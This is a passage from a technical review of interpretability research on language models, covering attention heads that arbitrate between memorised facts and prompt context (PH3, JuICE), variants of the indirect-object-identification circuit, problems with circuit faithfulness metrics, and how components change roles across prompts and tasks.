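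PH3 makes the model follow the prompt by setting the heads with the most negative scores to zero. To make the model use the remembered answer instead, PH3 removes heads chosen by a corresponding score for that answer.

Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, PH3 raised the use of memory from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent on average, and the use of the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. Restoring memory is therefore not always as hard as Yu and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues removed several heads instead of rescaling one, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false statement. In GPT-2 XL, use of memory was easier to increase than use of the prompt. Remembered answers rose from 59.2 to 97.9 per cent, while supplied answers rose from 40.8 to 68.9 per cent.

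Jin and colleagues found the heads using the capitals task, and removing them also worked on tasks about official languages, countries and continents. In GPT-2 XL, remembered answers rose from 42.2 to 74.4 per cent on languages and from 41.5 to 53.1 per cent on continents. They conclude that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads. But these tasks are all about geography, so the results don't show that the method would avoid the failure on CounterFact. In a broader test, on general questions with retrieved passages, PH3 gave an average improvement of 6.2 per cent in the share of correct answers found.

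Jin and colleagues did not measure what else the models lost. They acknowledge that the removed heads may have other functions, such as tracking long-range dependencies in the text.

### Heads whose effect reverses in a longer context

PH3 scores each head on one type of conflict, with the rest of the model intact. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenged both conditions in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They wrote three versions of each question, one with no false context, one with a single false sentence before the question, and one with a whole false paragraph before it. The paragraph might state that the capital of France is Beijing and praise the landmarks that make Beijing the heart of France.

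Most of their analysis used a version of Gemma with two billion parameters. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the one-sentence version, then removed the same heads in the paragraph version.

| Head removed | False answer, one sentence | False answer, paragraph | True answer, one sentence | True answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
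| 15.6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9.3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13.5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in probability. After a single false sentence, all four heads support the true capital, which makes them memory heads in Jin and colleagues' sense. After the paragraph, heads 9.3 and 13.5 support the false capital. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context, but the reversal is the same under either label.) Removing these two heads to make Gemma follow its documents would work with a one-sentence document but have the opposite effect with a paragraph. An instruction can cause similar role shifts.

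The effect of removing whole modules also depended on the prompt. Removing a layer's attention module raised the probability of the true answer in all three versions for only six of the 26 layers, and removing its MLP block did so for only one.

The paragraph differs from the sentence in more than its coherence. In the example about France, it names Beijing three times and ends in a question-and-answer format. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that merely stating the false fact twice instead of once made every Pythia model they tested favour the supplied answer on 85 to 97 per cent of prompts. The reversal in heads 9.3 and 13.5 may therefore have little to do with how persuasive the paragraph is.

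Li and colleagues also removed several heads together. They ranked the heads whose individual removal raised the probability of the true answer in the paragraph version, then removed increasing numbers of them.

| Heads removed | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

Removing the last seven heads erased almost half of the gain from removing the first three, which shows that the effects are not independent. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers scored it. Self-repair would also reduce the combined effect.

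Interference between the removals probably caused the decline, because a method that uses the outputs of the same heads from an undisturbed run did not show it. A less likely explanation is that some of the ten heads may not have helped on the test prompts even when removed alone, since Li and colleagues chose the heads on a small part of the data and tested them on the rest.

### Running the model twice

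That method is JuICE, short for Just Run Twice. It deals with the reversals when it selects heads and with the interference when it applies them:

1. Take four example questions in several versions, with and without conflicts. For each head, add various positive and negative multiples of its own output and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
2. Discard any head that lowers this probability in any version, treating positive and negative multiples separately. Rank the rest by their total gain and keep the top five for each sign, or the top ten in larger models.
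3. Run the model normally on a new prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
4. Run the same prompt again, adding a multiple of each saved output to the output that the head produces this time. A validation set determines the two multiples, one for each sign.

A control method, JuNE (Just Run Once), uses the same selection but rescales the heads during a single run. The two differ only in which output they multiply:

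$$\text{JuNE: } h_{\text{now}} + \beta\, h_{\text{now}} \qquad\qquad \text{JuICE: } h_{\text{now}} + \beta\, h_{\text{saved}}$$

In the first layer with an intervention, the two terms are identical. They can differ in later layers because the earlier changes alter the inputs to those heads. JuICE still applies the correction that suited the unmodified model, where each head had the effect it was selected for.

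Li and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of facts, covering capitals, languages, athletes' sports, authors, company founders and company headquarters. They used only the capitals set to choose which heads to scale. The table gives Gemma's average accuracy in per cent, counting only the true answer as correct.

| Method | No conflict | One sentence | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
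| Instruction to rely on memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| PH3, heads chosen with 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuNE, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE, two runs | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

For Gemma, the second run adds 16 points after a single false sentence and 21 after a paragraph. Other models gained less. In the paragraph version, Llama 3 8B rose from 73.7 per cent with one run to 84.7 with two, and OLMo 7B rose from 63.4 to only 66.5.

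The results on books are the most striking because the heads came from a geography task. When given a false paragraph about a book's author, Gemma named the true author 2.9 per cent of the time with one run and 68.0 per cent with two. This is progress over head 15.7 in Pythia, which failed on facts outside geography, although the models and data differ.

JuICE can also push a model towards the prompt. Li and colleagues chose the heads for this using proverbs, where the prompt asks for an ending other than the familiar one. Gemma's average over five datasets rose from 45.0 to 66.2 per cent with JuICE, compared with 52.4 per cent with JuNE. The gains transferred less well in this direction. In Llama 3, accuracy rose from 24.5 to 75.4 per cent on the proverbs, but only from 18.5 to 35.3 per cent on questions about passages with a swapped answer. A decoding method that compares the model's predictions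 with and without the passage did almost as well on those questions, at 34.7 per cent, without changing any heads.

The operator still has to decide whether to trust the model's memory or the context before running the model. In the tests that favoured memory, the conflicting context was always false, so they don't show how often the same setting would make a model ignore a correct update. One would expect the setting to do this if it works as intended.

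### How one head can hold both functions

Li and colleagues explain the failure of single-run removal with a model simple enough to calculate by hand. It has two layers with one head each and no MLP blocks, and it must do two tasks. In factual recall, it sees a subject such as "Poland" and must output the associated answer, "Warsaw". In induction, it must find an earlier occurrence of the final token and output whatever followed it. A conflict arises when one prompt calls for both, as in this artificial sequence of six tokens:

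*well – is – London – Poland – then – is*

The first head adds to each token a mark for the token before it, so "London" carries the mark "after *is*". At the final "is", the second head attends to tokens with that mark and also to any subject. Its output weights turn "London" into a higher score for "London" and "Poland" into a higher score for "Warsaw", so the same head both copies the supplied answer and recalls the remembered one.

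Suppose that, before scaling to a sum of one, the second head's attention is 12 on "London", 4 on "Poland" and 1 on each of the other four tokens. The total is 20. If the output weights multiply either answer by 10, the logits are

$$\text{London: } 10 \times \tfrac{12}{20} = 6 \qquad\qquad \text{Warsaw: } 10 \times \tfrac{4}{20} = 2$$

and the model gives the supplied answer. These numbers are invented, but the general formula is Li and colleagues'. With attention strengths $C_1$ for the mark and $C_2$ for the subject, and output strengths $C_3$ for copying and $C_4$ for recall, the remembered answer wins if $e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3$.

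Without the first head, "London" loses its mark, so the second head's attention to it falls from 12 to 1 and the total falls to 9. The second head now gives "London" 10 × 1/9 = 1.1 and "Warsaw" 10 × 4/9 = 4.4. This change in input has turned it from a context head into a memory head, even though its weights are the same.

| Intervention | Logit of "London" | Logit of "Warsaw" | Lead of "London" |
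|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 2.0 | +4.0 |
| Remove the first head | 1.1 | 4.4 | −3.3 |
| Remove the second head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run twice and subtract both saved outputs | −4.9 | 2.4 | −7.3 |

Removing either head alone reduces the lead of "London", so a method that scores heads one at a time will class both as context heads. If the method then removes both, the model loses its only route to "Warsaw" as well as the route to "London", so its answer will be no better than a guess.

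JuICE with a multiple of −1 avoids this. The first head receives the same input in both runs, so subtracting its saved output cancels it exactly. Only the second head's output remains, which is 1.1 for "London" and 4.4 for "Warsaw" (second row of the table). Subtracting its saved output of 6 and 2 gives −4.9 and 2.4. "Warsaw" ranks above every other token because the second run recovers more of the remembered answer than the subtraction removes.

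Li and colleagues also show that ordinary gradient training can produce a second head like this one, provided that the first head already works and the attention is simplified. But a model with a single head in its second layer must use that head for both functions. A model with hundreds of heads could use separate ones, so the example shows only that the two functions can share a head. It also suggests another remedy, scoring the heads again after each removal. Once the first head is removed, the second favours "Warsaw" by 3.3, so nobody looking for context heads would remove it. The drawback is the extra scoring.

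### Later evidence on shared heads

Two studies bear on how far real models mix these functions. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied conflicts between two remembered facts. They further trained four existing models on short biographies of invented people. Some of these people had two biographies that disagreed on a detail, such as which university they attended. For each question, they listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the competing answers. They repeated this with real facts, after training the models on true and altered versions.

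The researchers discarded heads that contributed strongly to both answers. On average, this left 5 to 11 of the 30 heads for real facts and 7 to 14 for invented people, so most of the influential heads supported both answers. The researchers used JuICE to amplify the heads for the answer the model had not given, and counted how often the model switched to it.

| Model | Invented people | Real facts | Real facts, shared heads discarded |
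|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92% | 57% | 73% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99% | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 48% | 56% |

Discarding the shared heads helped in three models and made no difference in the fourth. Pham and colleagues also tried copying head outputs from a version of each model trained without the contradictions. Discarding the shared heads made this method less successful on real facts, however. In OPT-2.7B, the success rate fell from 61 to 47 per cent.

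The researchers got these success rates by choosing heads separately for each question, using both candidate answers, so they had to know which answer they wanted. A fixed list of heads did much worse. When they patched only heads that recurred in at least half of the questions, the model switched its answer on at most 29 per cent of the real facts. They found no sign of a general circuit for settling conflicts.

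Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found a clearer separation between two tasks. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they removed each of the 336 heads in turn, once on prompts that contradicted the model's memory and once on a matched recall task. The two tasks shared none of their eight most important heads. Removing the eight conflict heads together reduced the logit difference by 6.76 on the conflict task and by 0.35 on recall. Removing the eight recall heads reduced it by 6.79 on recall and by 1.90 on the conflict task.

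This is compatible with shared heads, because a head that matters little when the model recalls a fact may still affect both answers when the prompt contradicts that fact. The result does suggest that, at least in this model, one can intervene on a conflict without much damage to ordinary recall.

The list of important heads also changed little with further training. Gupta and Gupta trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which raised its use of supplied answers from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent on the matching dataset. Seven of the top eight conflict heads remained on the list. Seven also remained after training on worked examples with conflicts.

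### Is memory harder to restore?

Yu and colleagues found it much easier to make a model copy an answer from the context than recall one from memory, while Jin and colleagues had at least as much success with recall. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (*To Copy or Not to Copy*, 2026) tested both interventions with a steering vector, the difference between a model's average activations on irrelevant and on relevant contexts. Multiplying the vector by −3 was enough to induce copying and worked at several places in the prompt. Restoring recall took a multiple of +30, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the model's text markedly less fluent.

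Steering the model towards copying from the prompt is easier in that it needs a weaker and less precisely placed intervention, but steering it towards the remembered answer was at least as successful. On one set of questions, when the prompt contained a relevant but false statement, steering made Gemma 2 2B give the remembered answer up to 66 per cent of the time, compared with almost never before. When the prompt mentioned the false answer only in an unrelated sentence, steering towards copying produced that answer up to 34 per cent of the time.

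Gupta and Gupta's steering experiments are consistent with this. They steered the model trained on preference pairs away from supplied answers at two and a half times the strength they had used to steer the original model towards them. The rate of supplied answers fell by 28 percentage points compared with a random direction of the same size, but the share of replies that gave neither answer clearly rose from 27 to 41 per cent. Removing context heads may avoid some of this increase, because it blocks the supplied answer without adding a large vector that affects everything else in the residual stream.

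### How much depends on the wording

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural tests on 31 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. The effect of a country's frequency was less consistent, appearing in 17 of the models but not in the largest, Qwen3 32B, possibly because a model trained on far more text stores facts about even rarely mentioned countries well. A coherent false paragraph increased the use of supplied answers in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

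The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. Qwen3 14B never favoured the remembered capital in the original question-and-answer format, but did so on 95 per cent of prompts when the same false statement was followed instead by an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Unrelated text could also change the result. Placing a passage of about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of supplied answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in a three-billion-parameter Ministral model.

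A rewording can thus shift a model's answers by more than reversing head 15.7 did in Pythia-1.4b. Fouilhé and colleagues did not repeat the head scaling with reworded questions, so it is unclear whether −0.7 would still be a good setting for that head. Li and colleagues did test JuICE on reworded prompts, using several new templates for each type of conflict. With the heads and multiples unchanged, Gemma's average accuracy fell from 75.3 to 64.5 per cent on prompts with a false sentence, and from 73.4 to 70.5 per cent on prompts with a false paragraph.

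## Changing the prompt and predicting what the circuit will do

Knowing a circuit should help someone predict the effect of rewording a prompt before running the model. The IOI circuit is a good test case because the algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to it is simple enough to apply by hand. It discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one.

### Repeating the right name

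If both names occur twice, the algorithm discards both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this case by inserting a short sentence about the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. In a control version, they inserted a sentence about John instead, to check whether the extra text alone hurts the model's performance.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked above the right one |
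|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Wang and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit which sentences would cause trouble, but not how much. If GPT-2 small had discarded both names, it would have ranked the wrong one higher about half the time, but it did so on less than a quarter of the prompts. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that the inhibition heads, which normally attend to the second "John", now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis did not cover.

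### A circuit that outperforms its model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined what the circuit itself does on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts add a remark such as "Mary was happy", so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts add another, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. A circuit that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John" on TripleIO prompts.

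They ran 200 prompts of each kind through GPT-2 small and through the 26-head circuit on its own. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so the ideal value is 1.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

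Nainani and colleagues say that the model still prefers the right name about 89 per cent of the time on DoubleIO. That figure is the average logit difference converted into a probability, considering only the two names, and not the share of prompts the model got right. The same conversion gives 77 per cent for TripleIO. The model got worse but still did much better than the guessing that the algorithm implies.

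More strangely, the circuit did almost as well on DoubleIO as on the original prompts, and slightly better on TripleIO, even though both variants were designed to make it fail. The model it was supposed to explain did worse on these prompts than on the originals.

### How the test hid the second "Mary"

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how researchers run a circuit on its own. They called it S2 hacking, where S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject, John.

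The IOI circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. In the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" into the duplicate token heads and leaves out the corresponding paths from other tokens. To isolate the circuit, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages, which don't contain information about which name a given prompt repeats. On a DoubleIO prompt, this replaces the paths from the second "Mary". The circuit therefore receives the evidence that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is too, so it suppresses "John" as usual and gets the right answer.

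The attention patterns fit this explanation. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 gives the two repeated names roughly equal weight, but in the isolated circuit it gives more to "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 and inhibition head 8.6 change in the same way. Head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives "John" more than twice as much in the circuit. Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small usually still ranks the right name higher.

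S2 hacking is an artefact of cutting paths that the full model keeps. The same artefact could appear in any circuit defined by token position when a new prompt puts important information at a position the circuit excludes.

### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths one token at a time to find out how the full model handles the variants. For DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads added ten edges and brought the circuit's score close to the model's. Restoring the paths from the first "Mary" had little effect. TripleIO needed ten more edges, from the third "Mary". They also repeated the path patching search across the whole model to check whether it used other heads on these prompts, and found none that they needed to add.

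| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Heads shared with the original circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edges shared with the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |

The edge percentages follow from the method, which kept all 110 original edges and only added to them. The absence of new heads is more informative.

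The extra edges lower the circuit's performance on the task but make it a better explanation. They send the inhibition heads a signal that "Mary" is repeated, and those heads then reduce the name movers' attention to both the right and the wrong answer. The same components can thus be connected to different inputs, and a list of heads does not show when this will happen. Strengthening the inhibition heads should help on an ordinary IOI sentence, but on a DoubleIO sentence it would presumably suppress both names more strongly.

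How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. It does better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head is a decision point. But when the right name is "Mary", extra attention to the first "Mary" should strengthen the signal that it is a repeat, which would hurt performance. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work.

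Name order also affected the circuits found by a different method. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. When a head attends to a token, their method removes the contributions of earlier components, starting with the most influential, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups that depended strongly on name order, while in Pythia 160M the groups depended more on small changes of wording. The signals that heads received differed systematically between groups. When the task was given in four languages, the circuits shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

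### What a faithfulness score measures

The score of 2.586 on TripleIO shows that a high faithfulness score can be a bad sign. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a version that also subtracts a baseline:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all circuit components ablated using a contrasting prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than this baseline, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. The score has no upper limit, and it can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's score.

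The score also depends heavily on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same IOI circuit in several ways. The original evaluation, which ablated whole heads, gave 87 per cent. Ablating individual edges at the specified token positions is arguably the fairest test of the original hypothesis, but it gave a median well over 100 per cent. Scores fell when the researchers ablated at every token position, or used activations from another prompt instead of averages.

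The result even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. In an invented example, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.2. Both pairs average 2.1, so averaging first gives 100 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 600 per cent, which average to about 338 per cent.

The first method hides that the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem with the real circuit, whose faithfulness varied widely from one prompt to the next, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit diverges most from its model. It found the Greater-Than circuit more robust than both the IOI circuit and a circuit for completing code documentation.

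The right ablation depends on the purpose, because the choice helps define the task. Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit must supply the information that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so that their workings were fully known. In one of them, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input, so it belonged to the circuit under zero ablation but not when its value was replaced with one from another input.

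### How often a circuit carries over

DoubleIO and TripleIO are variants of one task in one model. Rai and colleagues compared 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some variants of IOI had three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, which gave 136 pairs.

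| Outcome | All pairs | IOI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 3 |
| Only one of the two does | 86 | 14 |
| Neither does | 7 | 4 |

Changing the prompt could greatly reduce a circuit's faithfulness. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. For Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

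These counts may understate the failures, because Rai and colleagues recorded a failure only when a circuit scored too far below the variant's own circuit. A circuit that greatly outperformed the model, as the IOI circuit did on TripleIO, would have passed.

Structural overlap poorly predicted which circuits would carry over. The median overlap, measured as the share of edges in either circuit that appeared in both, was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one, and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

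A circuit can also score well on a varied set of prompts without representing a single mechanism. In Llama, a circuit found on an equal mixture of additions and box questions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on additions alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on box questions alone scored 0.12 on the additions. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit came from these two circuits.

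Some circuits are less sensitive to wording. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies the choice between singular and plural verbs when a distracting noun stands between the subject and the verb. Intervening on the circuit moved the model's preference 82 per cent of the way to the target with new subjects and 85 per cent with new verbs. The intervention also worked with added adjectives, introductory phrases and longer distracting phrases. The exception was an adverb placed directly after the distracting noun, possibly because the last components in the circuit work only when the verb follows a noun phrase.

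### Predicting errors from inside the model

Knowing a mechanism can still help predict errors if we can look inside the model as it processes the new prompt. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The model's accuracy on IOI fell from 98 to 83 per cent with names from another language, and to 71 per cent with reworded sentences.

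On familiar IOI prompts, the model represents whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located that representation, then copied its value from each new prompt into several familiar ones that the model answers correctly. If the model has computed the position correctly for the new prompt, it should now answer the familiar prompts with the name at that position. If it doesn't, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is wrong.

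The researchers measured how well this separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the foreign names it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence in its answer. It was the best method in eight of ten tests across five tasks. This makes it a promising way to flag errors on a given prompt, but it can't be used to predict which rewording will cause an error without first running the model on it.

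### How a model's earlier answer affects its next one

In a conversation the prompt changes without anyone rewording it, because each answer becomes part of the text before the next question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The questions come in pairs about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The experimenter inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and records the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, written $\ell$. The coupling between the questions is the difference:

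$$\kappa(q_1, q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes to } q_1) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No to } q_1)$$

In an invented example, a model gives "Yes, mainly a hobby" log-odds of 0.4 after saying that chess is a sport and 1.6 after denying it. These correspond to probabilities of 60 and 83 per cent. The coupling is the difference, 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2. A positive coupling would mean that saying chess is a sport made the model more likely to answer "Yes, mainly a hobby".

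The two conversations differ in a single token. For each question, subtracting the residual stream at that token for "No" from the stream for "Yes" gives a direction. Questions with more similar directions tend to have higher coupling. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models and was generally higher in the larger ones. Part of the correlation remained after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording. Because each direction comes from one question alone, their similarity predicts the coupling before the model has seen the two questions together.

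Removing one direction shared across all the topics left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model, whereas removing a random direction left most or all of it. Removing the shared direction did little harm to the prediction of ordinary text in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, as long as the first token of the prompt was left unchanged. But in three of the smaller models it also reversed between 22 and 40 per cent of the answers to questions asked on their own, so its effect was not limited to the coupling.

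The heads that respond to this direction are much less consistent. Armstrong ranked the heads in each model, then copied the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation to see how much of the coupling they reproduced.

| Instruction-tuned model | Share carried by the top ten heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.44 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 |
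| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 |

In the smallest models, the top ten heads carry all of the coupling, but at 70 to 72 billion parameters they carry only 0.28 to 0.40 of it. Part of this drop is expected, because ten heads are a much smaller fraction of a large model. But the share does not fall smoothly with size, and size is not the only cause. The top ten heads of Qwen2.5 7B carried 1.06 of the coupling before instruction tuning and 0.41 afterwards, although the network stayed the same size. A share above 1 means that the other heads push the opposite way. The other two models that Armstrong tested before and after instruction tuning showed a similar drop.

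The system prompt can matter even more. Most of the experiments used one telling the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. When Armstrong retested six models with a "helpful assistant" prompt instead, the same ten heads still carried 0.52 to 0.88 of the coupling in five of them. In the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, their share was −0.70, so heads that had produced the coupling under the survey prompt now reduced it. The proportion of question pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12 to 81 per cent. The similarity of the questions' directions still predicted the coupling, with a correlation of 0.60.

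## Giving the same heads a different instruction

Armstrong's two system prompts differ in many words, so it is hard to tell what reversed the effect of the ten heads. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) made a much smaller change in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They gave a model the same facts in two runs, asked a different question in each, and measured the same few components in both.

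### Three facts and two questions

The facts describe a small graph in which arrows may connect three nodes, A, B and C. Each prompt lists whether the arrows A → B, B → C and A → C are present. The nodes have invented names such as Pibepaka and Karaduki, so the model can't answer from memory. One pair of prompts looks like this, with letters in place of the names:

| | Compose path | Read direct edge |
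|---|---|---|
| Facts | A → B present, A → C absent, B → C present | The same |
| Question | Are both A → B and B → C present? | Is A → C present? |
| Right answer | True | False |

Three facts allow eight graphs, and the comparison uses only the four on which the two questions have opposite answers. Mohapatra and Bassett ran it on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Falcon-H1 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models ranked the right answer above the wrong one on 89 to 100 per cent of the prompts.

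### Influence and importance

In each model, the researchers followed three attention heads, called H1, H2 and H3 from earliest to latest, and one "residual site", a point in the residual stream a few layers after H3. In Gemma, the heads are 1.6, 26.9 and 32.7. They took all measurements at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For every model except the smallest, they searched for heads whose outputs distinguish True prompts from False ones and help the model answer correctly, so these heads are not a random sample.

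Influence is how far a later site moves when someone nudges an earlier head. To define "far", the researchers compare a site's average activation under the two questions. The difference gives the site a task direction, from which they remove the part that separates True from False. They then push head $i$ two standard deviations up its task direction in one run and two down in another, and record where a later site $j$ ends up along its own direction, again in standard deviations:

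$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{4}$$

In an invented example, H3 is at 0.35 after the upward push to H1 and at 0.27 after the downward one. Dividing the difference of 0.08 by the 4 standard deviations between the pushes gives an influence of 0.02, so moving H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by 0.02 standard deviations. The rest of the model runs normally, so this figure includes effects that pass through any component between H1 and H3. Path patching would separate those routes.

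Importance is how far the logit difference, $m$, falls under mean ablation, here with a site's average activation over reference prompts:

$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

If $m$ is 9 logits and falls to 6 after the replacement, the site's importance is 3 logits. A head can have high influence but low importance, because it may strongly affect a later head that contributes little to the answer.

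### Links that change with the question

The clearest example is H1 in the smaller Falcon model, with 32 prompts for each question.

| Link in Falcon-H1-1.5B | Compose path | Read direct edge |
|---|---|---|
| H1 to H2 | −0.0145 | +0.0010 |
| H1 to H3 | +0.0107 | +0.0238 |
| H1 to residual site | +0.0446 | +0.0346 |

The link from H1 to H2 changes sign, but its new value is so close to zero that the link is better described as fading than reversing. The link to H3 more than doubles, and the link to the residual site weakens. The new question therefore changes the relative sizes of H1's effects, not just their overall strength. Someone who studied H1 on one question and then rescaled it on the other would get a different mixture of downstream effects.

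Falcon-H1 models are hybrids in which every layer runs attention heads alongside a Mamba-2 branch, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at individual tokens (*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). Some of H1's influence may pass through those branches, so this sign change is not evidence about ordinary transformers.

The pure transformers showed changes too, and in the four larger models the largest changes involved H2. Its influence on H3 was stronger for the direct-edge question in Gemma and Llama, and its influence on the residual site was weaker in Qwen and the larger Falcon.

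Mohapatra and Bassett also asked whether influence changes more than importance does. They treated a model's six influence values as one vector and its four importance values as another, and measured the angle through which each vector turned between questions:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_{\text{path}} \cdot v_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert v_{\text{path}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{direct}}\rVert}$$

The influence vector turned further than the importance vector in all four of the larger models. But the residual site accounts for at least 97.8 per cent of the importance vector's squared length, and a vector dominated by one entry can hardly turn. In Gemma, replacing the residual site caused a loss of 8.04 logits on the path question and 3.31 on the direct-edge question. Despite this large change in importance, the importance vector turned by only 4 degrees. When the residual site is left out, the results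 are mixed.

| Model | Extra turn of influence, all sites | Influence, heads only | Importance, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

When only heads are counted, influence changes more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the four differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The individual links do change with the question, but the claim that they change more than the heads' contributions to the answer depends on including the residual site.

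### When a changed fact matters

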